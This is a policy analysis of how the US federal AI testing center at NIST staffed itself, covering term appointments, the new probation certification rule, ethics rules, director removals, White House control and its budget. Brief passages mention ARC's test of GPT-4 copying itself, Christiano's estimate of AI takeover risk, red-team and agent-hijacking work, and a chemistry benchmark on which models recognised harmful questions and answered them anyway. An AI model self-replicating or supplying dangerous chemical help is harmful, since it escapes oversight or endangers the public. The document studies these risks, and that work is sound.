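Six months after the first renaming, CAISI publicly appealed for software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, and experts in cybersecurity and measurement. NIST described the center as "a startup within government." NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, released on December 19, 2025, offered several ways to take part: "federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements, non-profit collaborations." Readers could fill in a short form, which was not a job application.

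The mix was close to 2024's. The list leaves out loans from universities and other agencies, but NIST gave the three routes only as examples.

"Non-profit collaborations" could have included IPA assignments but more likely meant research agreements. By March 2026 the center had agreements with organizations including RAND, Carnegie Mellon University, the company Scale AI, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agreements gave the center private benchmarks and data. Specialists at such organizations can contribute to the center's tests without NIST hiring them or giving them office space.

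CAISI had a similar arrangement inside the government. It chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, whose members included the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. The task force gave CAISI access to nuclear, cyber and other specialists who kept their own jobs. Such access can replace some details and IPA assignments, and it doesn't end when a loan expires. But the center cannot direct the specialists' work, and they will usually put their own agencies' work first.

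Partners did not fully replace staff. In the March slides, NIST asked its advisory committee how it could "accelerate partnerships and recruitment of talented AI researchers."

### Four jobs with an end date

Five CAISI job notices, apparently all from the first months of 2026, give a clearer picture of the terms on offer. NIST used direct hire for all five, explaining that it had a severe shortage of candidates. Each notice was for a different team:

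| Team | First year | Four-year limit | Written certification | Top-secret clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Assessment | Trial period | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Agent Security | Trial period | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Applied Systems | Trial period | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Cyber | Trial period | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Chemical and biological security | Probationary period | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

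The Frontier Assessment team wanted someone to design tests, track competition with other countries, and brief officials. NIST wrote that the appointment "may be extended up to four years without further competition," repeating a sentence from the institute's notices of late 2024. These jobs were almost certainly term appointments. NIST did not say how long the appointment would last before any extension, so an applicant could not tell whether it would be one year or three.

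For Agent Security, NIST wanted engineers and scientists who could attack AI systems and find their weaknesses. It counted only experience, not degrees, toward either job, which suited self-taught engineers from industry. An academic would have been a better match for Applied Systems, where NIST wanted a scientist with a record of peer-reviewed research to study how AI performs in workplaces.

The Cyber job was much harder to fill. NIST required experience in offensive hacking and a current TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to some of the government's most sensitive intelligence. Few professors or engineers at AI companies have one. Most people who hold one work for the military, the intelligence agencies or their contractors. Requiring a clearance from the start avoids a long wait for a new investigation, but it excludes many of the people outside the government whom direct hire is meant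 to reach. A permanent employee at an intelligence agency would also give up a secure job for one with an end date.

All five jobs were outside any union bargaining unit and required an annual financial disclosure, which NIST did not routinely ask of domestic guest researchers. Applicants for at least the four term jobs had to certify that they had written any answers to optional questions without help from ChatGPT or similar tools.

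The notices do not show how many people CAISI hired. NIST reserved the right to select several people from one notice, and it could also have selected none.

### When silence ends the job

The four term notices warned applicants that NIST could require a one-year trial period, after which "your employment will be terminated unless you receive certification, in writing." The certification has to state that keeping the employee advances the public interest. Applicants in 2024 had not faced this warning.

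The warning comes from Executive Order 14284, *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service*, which Trump signed on April 24, 2025, less than two months after the dismissals at NIST. The order created a new civil service rule on probationary and trial periods, and in June OPM changed its regulations to match.

Under the old rules, new employees completed probation if they were still employed when it ended, so a manager who wanted someone to leave had to act before then. Under the new rule, a manager has to act to keep an employee, who loses the job if nobody signs the certification.

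The case for the change is reasonable. Probation is supposed to be the last stage of hiring, and a deadline makes it harder for managers to avoid an awkward decision about a weak employee. Biden's OPM had already advised supervisors to make that decision actively, and Trump's order made it a requirement.

NIST listed four things it may consider in the decision: the employee's performance and conduct, the agency's needs and interests, the organizational goals of the agency or the government, and the efficiency of the federal service. A tester could do excellent work for a year and still lose the job because priorities had changed. In February 2025 agencies blamed performance, but an agency that lets a trial period run out can cite its own needs instead.

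The rule also makes vacancies at the top riskier for new staff, because someone with the authority to certify them must now be in place and paying attention as their probation ends. Under the old default, a missing or distracted manager was little threat to someone at that stage.

Suppose an engineer joined the Agent Security team on April 6, 2026, on a two-year appointment with a trial period. She needs a certification by early April 2027. If she gets it, she is fairly secure until April 2028, when NIST can let the appointment expire or extend it, with a further extension possible until April 2030. After that, she would normally have to compete for a new job, however good her work. Under the 2024 rules, her end dates would have been the same, but she would have passed the first year without a certification unless NIST had acted to remove her.

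None of this applies to a professor on detail or a guest researcher, because NIST has not appointed them.

### A job that may be permanent

In NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, the center was looking for someone on its chemical and biological team to design tests of whether AI models could help with biological or chemical weapons. This notice differed in having no four-year limit and in referring to a "probationary period" instead of a trial period. NIST had used the same term for the permanent policy analyst job in 2024.

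The post was therefore probably permanent, although the notice does not use that word. The surviving copy, dated May 1, 2026, is on a commercial job board that lists the employer as a Navy command. The text clearly describes a job at CAISI, so the site got the employer wrong and could also have left out a paragraph.

The missing certification clause is weak evidence of better terms. Trump's order also covers probation in permanent jobs, so the biologist would normally need a written certification too. The job is in NIST's scientific career path, where probation could last up to three years. If NIST still applied that longer period, a biologist who started in the summer of 2026 might not have full protection until 2029. A term engineer who started at the same time could have full protection in 2027, but would have to leave or find a new appointment by 2030.

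The salary range was $121,785 to $197,200. The top was about 3% above NIST's 2024 maximum, so the pay gap with AI companies had narrowed little. CAISI seems to have offered permanent jobs where it most needed a specialist with a security clearance to build relationships with other agencies. It continued to offer fixed-term jobs for the general testing of frontier models.

### No openings

By the fall of 2026, the recruiting had stopped. NIST's careers page, created on February 3, 2026, and last updated on September 30, listed the five teams that had advertised and a Partnerships team, each marked "not hiring at this time." The biologist notice was still circulating in May, so the halt probably began between May and September.

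NIST gave no reason for the halt. The teams may have filled their posts. Money is another possible reason, since the center's allocation had not grown since 2024. Politics may also have played a part. The June *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a Wall Street Journal story headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow." There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

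The terms of work were also stricter. Employees had to be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, whereas in November 2024 the institute had advertised for a model tester who could live anywhere in the country. NIST added that "some forms of engagement" might allow other arrangements, presumably for guests and outside partners.

When the center had no vacancies for ordinary employees, it could still bring in researchers through the NRC Research Associateship Program, in which the Applied Systems team took part. The National Academies use this program to place researchers in federal laboratories for limited periods. The program accepts applications in February and August.

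The budget gives a rough idea of the possible staff size. The middle of the biologist's salary range is about $160,000, and benefits might add a third. At that cost, $10 million would pay for about 47 people if the center spent nothing on computing, travel or offices, so that allocation alone could support well under 47 employees. NIST could have added money from elsewhere, though, and the allocation would not have to cover partners or guests with other sponsors. NIST described the teams only as "small."

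The certification rule matters more with a small staff. Anyone who joined on a one-year trial in the spring of 2026 will need a written certification by the spring of 2027. If the hiring halt lasts until then, the center could not easily replace a tester it failed to certify.

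## Outside ties, removals and control of the staff

Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, or for universities and nonprofits with their own interests and opinions. Federal ethics rules require staff to disclose their finances, stay out of some decisions, and sometimes sell shares. The rules do not cover beliefs, which were the main issue in a dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024. They also do not stop the government from removing someone because of a former employer, as it reportedly did to Collin Burns in April 2026. By November 2026 the center had lacked a permanent director for more than three months, and some of its officials were reportedly answering to the White House.

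### What experts bring with them

FedScoop pointed out that the five leaders Raimondo named in April 2024 included academics from Stanford and USC and a former OpenAI manager. The manager, Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after leaving OpenAI. ARC is a nonprofit that helped test OpenAI's GPT-4 model in 2023. It found GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself and spreading without human help, according to an Ars Technica article reposted on NewsBlur. Few people had run such a test, so the work prepared him very well for the institute, but it also tied him to a company whose models the institute would be testing.

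An expert with outside ties might be too lenient with a former employer, or favor the university that still pays their salary. The government might also remove a good expert because it dislikes their former employer. Ethics rules are designed to limit employers' influence, but they don't protect experts from hostile officials. That protection depends on civil service law, which gives new employees very little of it.

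Nonprofits can have influence too. Jason Matheny held senior roles in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022, before the institute existed. The Washington Examiner reported that he used a "little-known law," probably the IPA, to bring in staff. He and his recruits had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest, but the ties do not show that the funder directed anyone, because people who worry about the same risks often work at the same organizations.

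### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosure lets an agency's ethics officials look for conflicts in the financial reports that staff file.

Recusal means staying out of a matter. The U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take a substantial part in a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, a current outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating a job, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Under the government's standards of conduct, an employee who leaves a company should normally stay out of matters to which it is a party for a year, if a reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality. The agency can make an exception to this second rule.

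Divestment means selling the shares or other assets that create the conflict. An agency can require it when recusal would keep an employee from doing a central part of the job.

Suppose an engineer left OpenAI in June 2024, kept her shares, and joined the institute to test models. She could not test OpenAI's models while she owned the shares. Even after selling them, she would normally need permission to work on those models until June 2025. The institute had testing agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic, so she would be excluded from work under one of the two. The institute had about a dozen staff, so it could not work around this as easily as an agency with hundreds of testers.

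People on IPA details count as federal employees under these rules. The rules are stricter for them in one respect than for someone who has resigned from a company. A professor on loan still works for the university, so the university's financial interests count as well as the professor's own. For example, a professor on loan from Stanford could not help decide whether Stanford should receive a grant, but could normally work on general guidance that affected all universities in the same way.

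| | Federal employee | Professor on an IPA detail | Guest researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Confidential or public financial report, depending on the post | Same rules as for an employee | Less for US guests, unless the agreement requires more |
| Recusal | Matters affecting personal finances; usually a former employer's matters for a year | The same, plus matters affecting the university's finances | Set by the agreement |
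| Divestment | The agency can require it | The agency can require it | Set by the agreement |

There seems to be no public account of who at the institute stepped aside from a test or sold shares, so it is hard to say how well the rules worked there.

The rules are also weak on future employers. An employee who is negotiating for a job with a company must not work on matters that affect it, but one who hopes to work there next year still can. This gap matters more for staff on fixed terms. A tester whose appointment ends in 2028 will need another job, and the companies whose models she tests are among the most likely to offer one, so she has more reason to please them than a tenured professor does.

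### The House letter

The first public dispute over the institute's outside ties came before it had a director. On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They were the leading Republican and Democrat on the full committee and on two of its subcommittees, according to the Office of Representative Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

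Besides complaining about the lack of an announced competition for grants, the members criticized AI safety research. They wrote that its findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from subject experts. Researchers also disagreed about basic definitions. The members wanted NIST to hold the people it funded to the standards that apply to other federal research, and asked for a briefing. They warned that developing good tests could take years and that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right."

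The lawmakers did not name the organizations that worried them. A Politico story, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified one as RAND, citing an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. The letter's footnotes listed a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. According to the same Politico story, NIST would almost certainly need outside researchers.

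The members' concern about quality was reasonable, and it applied to recruits as well as grants. If AI safety researchers mostly cite one another, an institute that hires them may acquire their blind spots. But the committee's preference for slow, careful work conflicted with Biden's order, which gave NIST deadlines within months.

The letter did not oppose the institute's existence. By the spring of 2026, one signatory, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, was calling for Congress to make the center a permanent part of NIST, MeriTalk reported. RAND was by then one of the center's research partners.

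### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared the institute would become less objective because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. They were not objecting to his years at OpenAI. Raimondo had reportedly chosen Christiano herself.

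The evidence for a staff revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation." It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. In April, after Raimondo announced the appointment, Ars Technica found no public statement from any NIST employee who was considering resigning. It also reported that the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. Some employees probably objected, but there is no public sign that anyone quit.

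Critics outside NIST spoke openly. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that Biden's order had directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios." She thought the appointment followed from that mistake and wanted NIST to study what people do with technology. Others feared that a focus on extinction would draw attention away from existing harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

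Christiano's critics could quote a blog post in which he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He described the numbers as guesses that often changed. He had also said that current risks were low enough for companies to keep developing AI if they had a good enough plan for noticing and responding to greater risks, so he seemed unlikely to use the institute to stop the industry.

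Christiano's best-known defender was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. He told VentureBeat that Biden's order required work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified." On X he added that the quick hire should be celebrated because the order's deadlines required speed. But he also sympathized with NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks." He said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it really would drive out NIST's best people. She went ahead with it. In NIST's announcement, she called the new leaders "the best in their fields," and Locascio also welcomed them.

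Ethics rules could not have settled this argument. Christiano had left OpenAI more than a year earlier, so the one-year rule on former employers no longer covered the company, and an opinion about extinction is not a financial interest. Outsiders can check an expert's beliefs against the evidence only if the institute publishes its methods and results. Christiano's critics were right that someone who expects catastrophe may look harder for dangerous abilities than for biased outputs, but Biden's order had already made looking for dangerous abilities part of the job.

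### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced him almost immediately. Press accounts disagree on how far his appointment had gone. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says the administration pushed him out because of his ties to the company, after four days. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that he was hired and "then fired within days."

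Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's article originally said he would leave CAISI but was later corrected, so he may never have formally started.

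Whether Burns had started the job probably made little difference to him, though it would matter in an ordinary employment dispute. Four days in, he would almost certainly have lacked full protection against dismissal, and if he had not started, he had no federal job from which to appeal his removal.

The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security." Mitchell cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview model despite the dispute.

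Burns's work at Anthropic was a legitimate reason to hesitate over him. His LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked there since December 2024, so the one-year rule would normally have kept him out of the center's dealings with the company until well into 2027. That would have made him much less useful as director, because Anthropic is one of the leading developers. The government's lawsuit with Anthropic made the problem worse.

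But his employment history was public, so ethics officials could have seen this conflict before the department chose him. They could have dealt with it by having a deputy handle matters involving Anthropic, or by authorizing him to take part. If the Post's account is right, the decision came from the White House after it discovered the connection, which looks more like hostility to Anthropic than an ordinary ethics review. The department has not publicly confirmed that reason.

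Burns's removal may have made recruiting harder. An engineer at an AI company now has to consider whether the White House will be on good terms with that company a year later. Nobody at the company can control that, and selling shares or agreeing to stay out of certain tests doesn't remove the risk.

### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

The next director, Chris Fall, was a politically safer choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, the nonprofit with the large NIST cybersecurity contract. He therefore had an outside tie too, though not to a company whose models the center tested.

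Fall resigned on July 20, 2026, three months after taking over. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and Trump's spokesperson declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down* counts Fall as the second CAISI director to resign within three months, treating Burns's exit as a resignation.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department had not said so in April, when its spokesman announced him as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Officials may have privately agreed on this with him, or they may have offered the explanation to make an abrupt departure look planned. No public evidence links his resignation to his past employers.

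Arvind Raman, NIST's director, also became acting director of the center. He was a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had been sworn in at NIST only on June 30. The Commerce official said Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. It had not done so by November 8, according to ABC News.

The vacancy came as the center's work was becoming more important. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, reported that the White House had made the center one of its main ways to judge which new models were a real advance in hacking or other abilities. Raman could speak for the center inside NIST, but he also had to run the rest of a large agency.

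### The moves to the White House

On October 12, 2026, Reuters summarized a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

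According to the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month Burns arrived and left. On June 26, Senator Budd wrote a letter about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios, not to Lutnick or NIST, which supports the idea that the two men already had influence at the center.

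The Associated Press story of November 8 is vaguer. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that people at the center had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office. The story does not give the number of people asked, so they may not be the same three officials.

Neither account shows that these moves were details, the formal loans that earlier took Kamie Roberts and Mark Latonero from NIST to the White House. The October plan to "move" officials could have meant details or permanent transfers. The November account fits a simpler arrangement, in which officials keep their NIST jobs and take direction from someone at the White House.

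Under an informal arrangement like that, NIST would still pay the staff, review their performance and decide whether to keep them after a trial year, while the White House influenced their daily work. An employee given conflicting instructions might not know whose to follow, and outsiders would find it hard to tell who was responsible for a test result.

### Independence or influence

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also feared that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy in the public interest.

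In 2024, Rumman Chowdhury told VentureBeat that an organization's place in the larger institution "matters a lot, especially politically." She saw the decision to put the institute inside NIST as a sign that the government wanted science to come before politics.

Others see an advantage in the new arrangement. The Associated Press reported that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Test results are also more useful if they reach the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model, and a center whose acting director has another full-time job may struggle to get their attention. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, although the center tests OpenAI's models and the company therefore has its own interest in how the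 center develops.

Both sides can exaggerate how much changed in October. The center never had legal independence from the Commerce Department or the president, although the Associated Press called it an "independent division" of the department. The White House had also used its power over the center well before the reported moves. In April it reportedly forced out Burns. In June, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on models, according to the Wall Street Journal account in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*.

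The critics have the stronger case so far. A scientist at NIST who received an improper request could refer it to a NIST manager, and informal reporting weakens that protection. No public evidence shows that anyone at the White House has altered a test result, but outsiders would probably not notice if someone had, because the center no longer publishes its reports. Most of the benefits are still only hoped for. The center's allocation had not increased by November, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it.

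## Did temporary staffing make the institute fragile?

An institution is fragile if it can no longer do its work when its leaders or their priorities change. Temporary staffing left the institute badly exposed to dismissals in early 2025, but the dismissals largely did not affect it, and it kept producing evaluations and guidance under its second and third names. Its clearest setback was the reported order in June 2026 to pause public reports on models, which came from officials whose power did not depend on how NIST had hired the institute's staff.

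### The argument

The case against temporary staffing has four premises:

1. Much of the staff held a status that was limited in time or easy to revoke.
2. Such a status makes people cheap to remove.
3. The removals of 2025 followed status.
4. Those removals cost the institute capability.

The first two are enough to show a risk, but blaming temporary staffing for actual damage requires all four. An organization can be fragile without failing, so the institute's survival in 2025 does not prove that it was sturdy.

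### How much of the staff was temporary

There is still no public count of the staff by employment status. Four of the institute's seven leaders in 2024 (Russell, Reich, Christiano and Kelly) probably had little or no job protection at NIST.

The evidence on everyone else is indirect. Ball wrote that virtually all of the staff were on probation, but gave no figures. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* offers some support. This March 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, puts the center's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees, most of them scientists and engineers with experience at AI companies, universities or startups. Many of them had probably come to NIST from outside government, and NIST could keep permanent scientists on probation for up to three years.

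The premise is therefore probably true of early 2025, though partly because the office was so new. If the institute had hired only permanent employees and stopped hiring at the end of 2024, nearly all of them would have finished probation and had full protection by the end of 2027. A fixed-term job, however, stays temporary, and four of the center's five known job notices from 2026 were for fixed-term jobs. The center was still choosing limited terms long after the rush of its first year.

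### The price of removing someone

The law makes temporary staff easy to remove, but removing them can still provoke political opposition. The reported plan of February 2025 drew quick protests.

Congress has since added some obstacles to cuts. The spending law for fiscal 2026 requires the agencies it covers, including the Commerce Department, to give 45 days' notice of layoffs and other personnel actions, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Agencies also need the appropriations committees' approval before cutting any program named in the statement accompanying the law, and the center is one of those programs. These conditions probably protect the program better than any one job in it, because letting a single tester's appointment expire may not count as cutting a program.

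Easy removal can also help an agency hire. The America First Policy Institute argues that strong job protection discourages agencies from hiring unless they badly need to. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute had funding for only one year, and it might have hired fewer testers if NIST could have offered only permanent posts with full protection from the first day. A permanent staff of six would have been fragile too, since two resignations would have removed a third of it.

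### Whether the removals followed status

Employment status determined who went on the lists in January 2025, but not who lost their jobs. Most of the institute's staff were apparently eligible for dismissal, yet none of the 73 people the Commerce Department dismissed from NIST is known to have worked at the institute.

Permanent status did not keep people at NIST either, as the voluntary departures from the Computer Security Division showed. Civil service protection gives employees the right to stay, but it does little to help an agency keep those who would rather leave. Reich also left by choice, though being on loan made it easier for him to leave.

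### What the center has produced

Capability is hard to observe directly, so published work has to serve as a proxy. NIST lists about 20 items from the center, dating from late 2024 to late 2026. Four predate the first renaming, and at least two came out under the newest name.

| Name at the time | Examples of published work |
|---|---|
| AISI | A joint pre-release test with the British institute; a second draft of guidelines for developers; experiments on agent hijacking |
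| CAISI | Evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and 2026; an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai; documents on test statistics and on monitoring AI after release |
| CAISSI | Practices for handling incidents during training and testing; a draft on measuring uplift |

The work continued after Kelly and the professors left. The 2025 DeepSeek study compared the performance and censorship of Chinese and American models, and the America First Policy Institute cites it as an example of the center's leading evaluations. The think tank also calls the center "the government's densest concentration of AI talent." It was arguing for a larger budget, so it had a reason to praise the center, but it had no obvious reason to flatter an office that the Biden administration created.

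The headcount did not collapse either. The center had 20 to 30 employees in early 2026, probably at least as many as the institute had in 2024, even by Reich's higher estimate. Turnover may still have been high. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center "has experienced departures," without saying how many.

The international network that Reich helped launch has also survived, even if NIST lost some of his contacts when he left. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and it has published a list of practices for measuring AI systems.

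A count of publications is a crude measure because it gives a short notice about a partnership the same weight as months of testing, and it leaves out the center's private work for companies and other agencies. Some of the documents may also owe a good deal to the rest of NIST. For example, NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyze their results, and NIST had expertise in statistical analysis long before it had an AI institute. The evaluations of particular models are better evidence about the center's own testers.

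### Did publication stop?

The Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8, 2026, opened by stating that the center had stopped publishing its research. Further down, it reported more specifically that Congress had started asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing.

The broader statement does not fit NIST's list well. One item concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, about two months after officials reportedly ordered the pause. The incident practices carry the center's newest name, so they date from late September at the earliest. The uplift draft came out on November 24 and is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

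NIST does not date the items in its list. The uplift draft certainly appeared after the Associated Press story. The other two may have as well, in which case the story was accurate when it came out. But the pause more likely covered reports on particular models, not general guidance. It may also have applied mainly to American models. The three models NIST names in its items from 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) are all Chinese. Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center the task of publishing evaluations of Chinese models, among others, whereas a bad result for an American model could embarrass a company the administration wants to succeed. Another recent item describes joint work with the British institute, which may have involved an American model.

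The pause is weak evidence of fragility, because an office that is barred from releasing a finished report can still do the work. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and the center completed an assessment of it, so its testers were still working around the time of the order.

### Capability outside the payroll

Some of the center's capability belongs to its partners. In February 2025, the month of the threatened dismissals, the institute announced a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI. The first benchmark from the agreement appeared on October 28, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

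The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time. The best scored roughly 67%. Models often identified a question's potential for harm and answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

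Scale's employees did not depend on NIST for their jobs, so the project could continue through two renamings and several changes of director, though it still took 20 months. The center also had to contribute its own staff, who worked alongside Scale's research lead, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, who runs government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that the government should analyze the results and make the policy decisions. To do that, the government needs testers who understand the benchmark well.

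### Law, politics and leadership

The table compares the role of temporary status in the main events since 2025 with other likely causes.

| Event | Role of temporary status | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened dismissals, February 2025 | Large; probation put people on the lists | Government-wide job cuts |
| Reich's departure, January 2025 | Moderate; he had a job to return to | Change of president; his own research |
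| Renaming and new tasks, June 2025 | None | No statute; new priorities |
| Removal of Collin Burns, April 2026 | Small; he had little protection | Reported hostility to Anthropic |
| Pause in public reports, June 2026 | None known | White House control |
| Hiring halt, by September 2026 | None known | Money, politics or filled posts |

A statute could have limited Lutnick's freedom to rename the institute and rewrite its tasks, but it would not necessarily have protected the staff. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) notes that the CHIPS and Science Act established the CHIPS Program Office. The CHIPS offices still accounted for 42 of NIST's 73 dismissals. The Commerce Department also ended its contract with the organization running a national semiconductor research center, and NIST took over managing $7.4 billion in research funds. An act of Congress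 makes an office hard to abolish but still leaves an administration a lot of freedom over who works there and how.

Political priorities explain more of the table than anything else, and they also affect what the center may do next. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported. A government testing center is an obvious candidate to monitor them, if the administration wants it to.

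Politics partly caused the turnover of directors, but the turnover also causes problems of its own. Without a full-time director, the center has nobody whose main job is to argue for its budget and decide whom to hire.

Temporary status could still have done harm that would not show in published work. A first-year tester who needs a written certification to stay risks more than a fully protected colleague if she refuses a senior official's request to soften a finding. There is no public case of this at the center. But this pressure is a better reason to worry about temporary staffing than the dismissals of 2025, because it can do harm without anyone losing a job.

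### The budget: $10 million or $55 million

A small budget is another possible cause of the center's troubles, but published budget figures conflict. Cummings (2026) reported in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post for a company that sells grant-writing tools, that the center had received $55 million for fiscal 2026, the most in its history.

Congress's wording shows this is wrong. The statement accompanying the spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement at NIST, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for work through the center. The center can therefore get at most $10 million of the agency's $55 million minimum. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) gives the same two amounts, and Cummings's breakdown later in the post also gives the center $10 million.

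The statement is not part of the law's text, but the law gives it the same effect on how money is allocated as a formal statement from House and Senate negotiators (Congressional Record, 2026). Agencies normally follow such statements closely.

The center's actual budget may be slightly higher. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, described a plan to raise it from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The plan was part of Trump's budget request, so the administration was apparently not trying to deprive the center of money. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House version gave them $725.4 million. The center would grow while the agency shrank, and staff elsewhere in NIST would have less time and money to help it.

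NIST's total funding rose to $1.85 billion in 2026 from $1.16 billion the year before, but about $663 million of that was for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. NIST told its advisory committee in March that, without those projects, funding for the laboratories fell by about $13 million.

The Associated Press put the center's annual budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. The America First Policy Institute found a wider gap in total commitments, with $30 million for the American center since its founding and more than $330 million for the British one. Singapore's institute had $39 million and Canada's $36 million, often for narrower tasks.

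Lack of money limits how much the center can do, especially because testing requires expensive computing power. The think tank reported that the center had "more missions than people" and was receiving more and more requests from other agencies. But the center's allocation was about the same in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so funding cannot explain why its situation changed so abruptly during those years.

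### DARPA and the British institute

Other government bodies manage well with staff on limited terms. Program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, usually stay for three to five years. This deliberate limit brings in people with new ideas and discourages anyone from spending a career defending an old project.

DARPA also has sources of continuity that the institute lacked. Career employees handle its contracts, finances and security. Its managers arrive and leave at different times, so a newcomer has colleagues who know how the agency works. It spends several billion dollars a year, mostly on research by companies and universities, whose contracts can continue after a manager leaves.

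The comparison is limited because a DARPA manager chooses and supervises other people's research, while the institute's testers did much of the technical work themselves. More of the institute's knowledge would therefore leave with them.

The British institute is a closer match. Like the American one, it began without an act of the legislature and employs technical staff on limited terms. It survived a change of government in July 2024 and a change of name in February 2025, when "Safety" became "Security." A testing institute can therefore survive with limited-term staff and no statute. The British one also had far more money and an incoming government that wanted to keep it, and we can't tell from one case which of these mattered more. British officials did not threaten new employees with mass dismissal, so nobody knows how well the institute would have coped with that.

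### Planning for departures

The timing of departures can matter as much as their number. Suppose a center has 24 testers on four-year terms. If their start dates are evenly spread, six leave each year, and 18 remain to train the replacements. If 16 of them started in the same year, the center loses two-thirds of its testers in the year those terms end.

Now suppose eight of the 24 posts are permanent and the other 16 have staggered terms. Four people leave on schedule each year, and the center always has some testers who remember how it examined earlier models. Permanent staff can resign too, but they are unlikely to all leave at once unless something has gone badly wrong.

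The institute hired many of its first staff within about a year. Anyone who joined in 2024 and gets the full four years will reach the limit in 2028, a presidential election year. NIST could avoid a cluster of departures by extending some appointments for less than the maximum, or by hiring replacements early.

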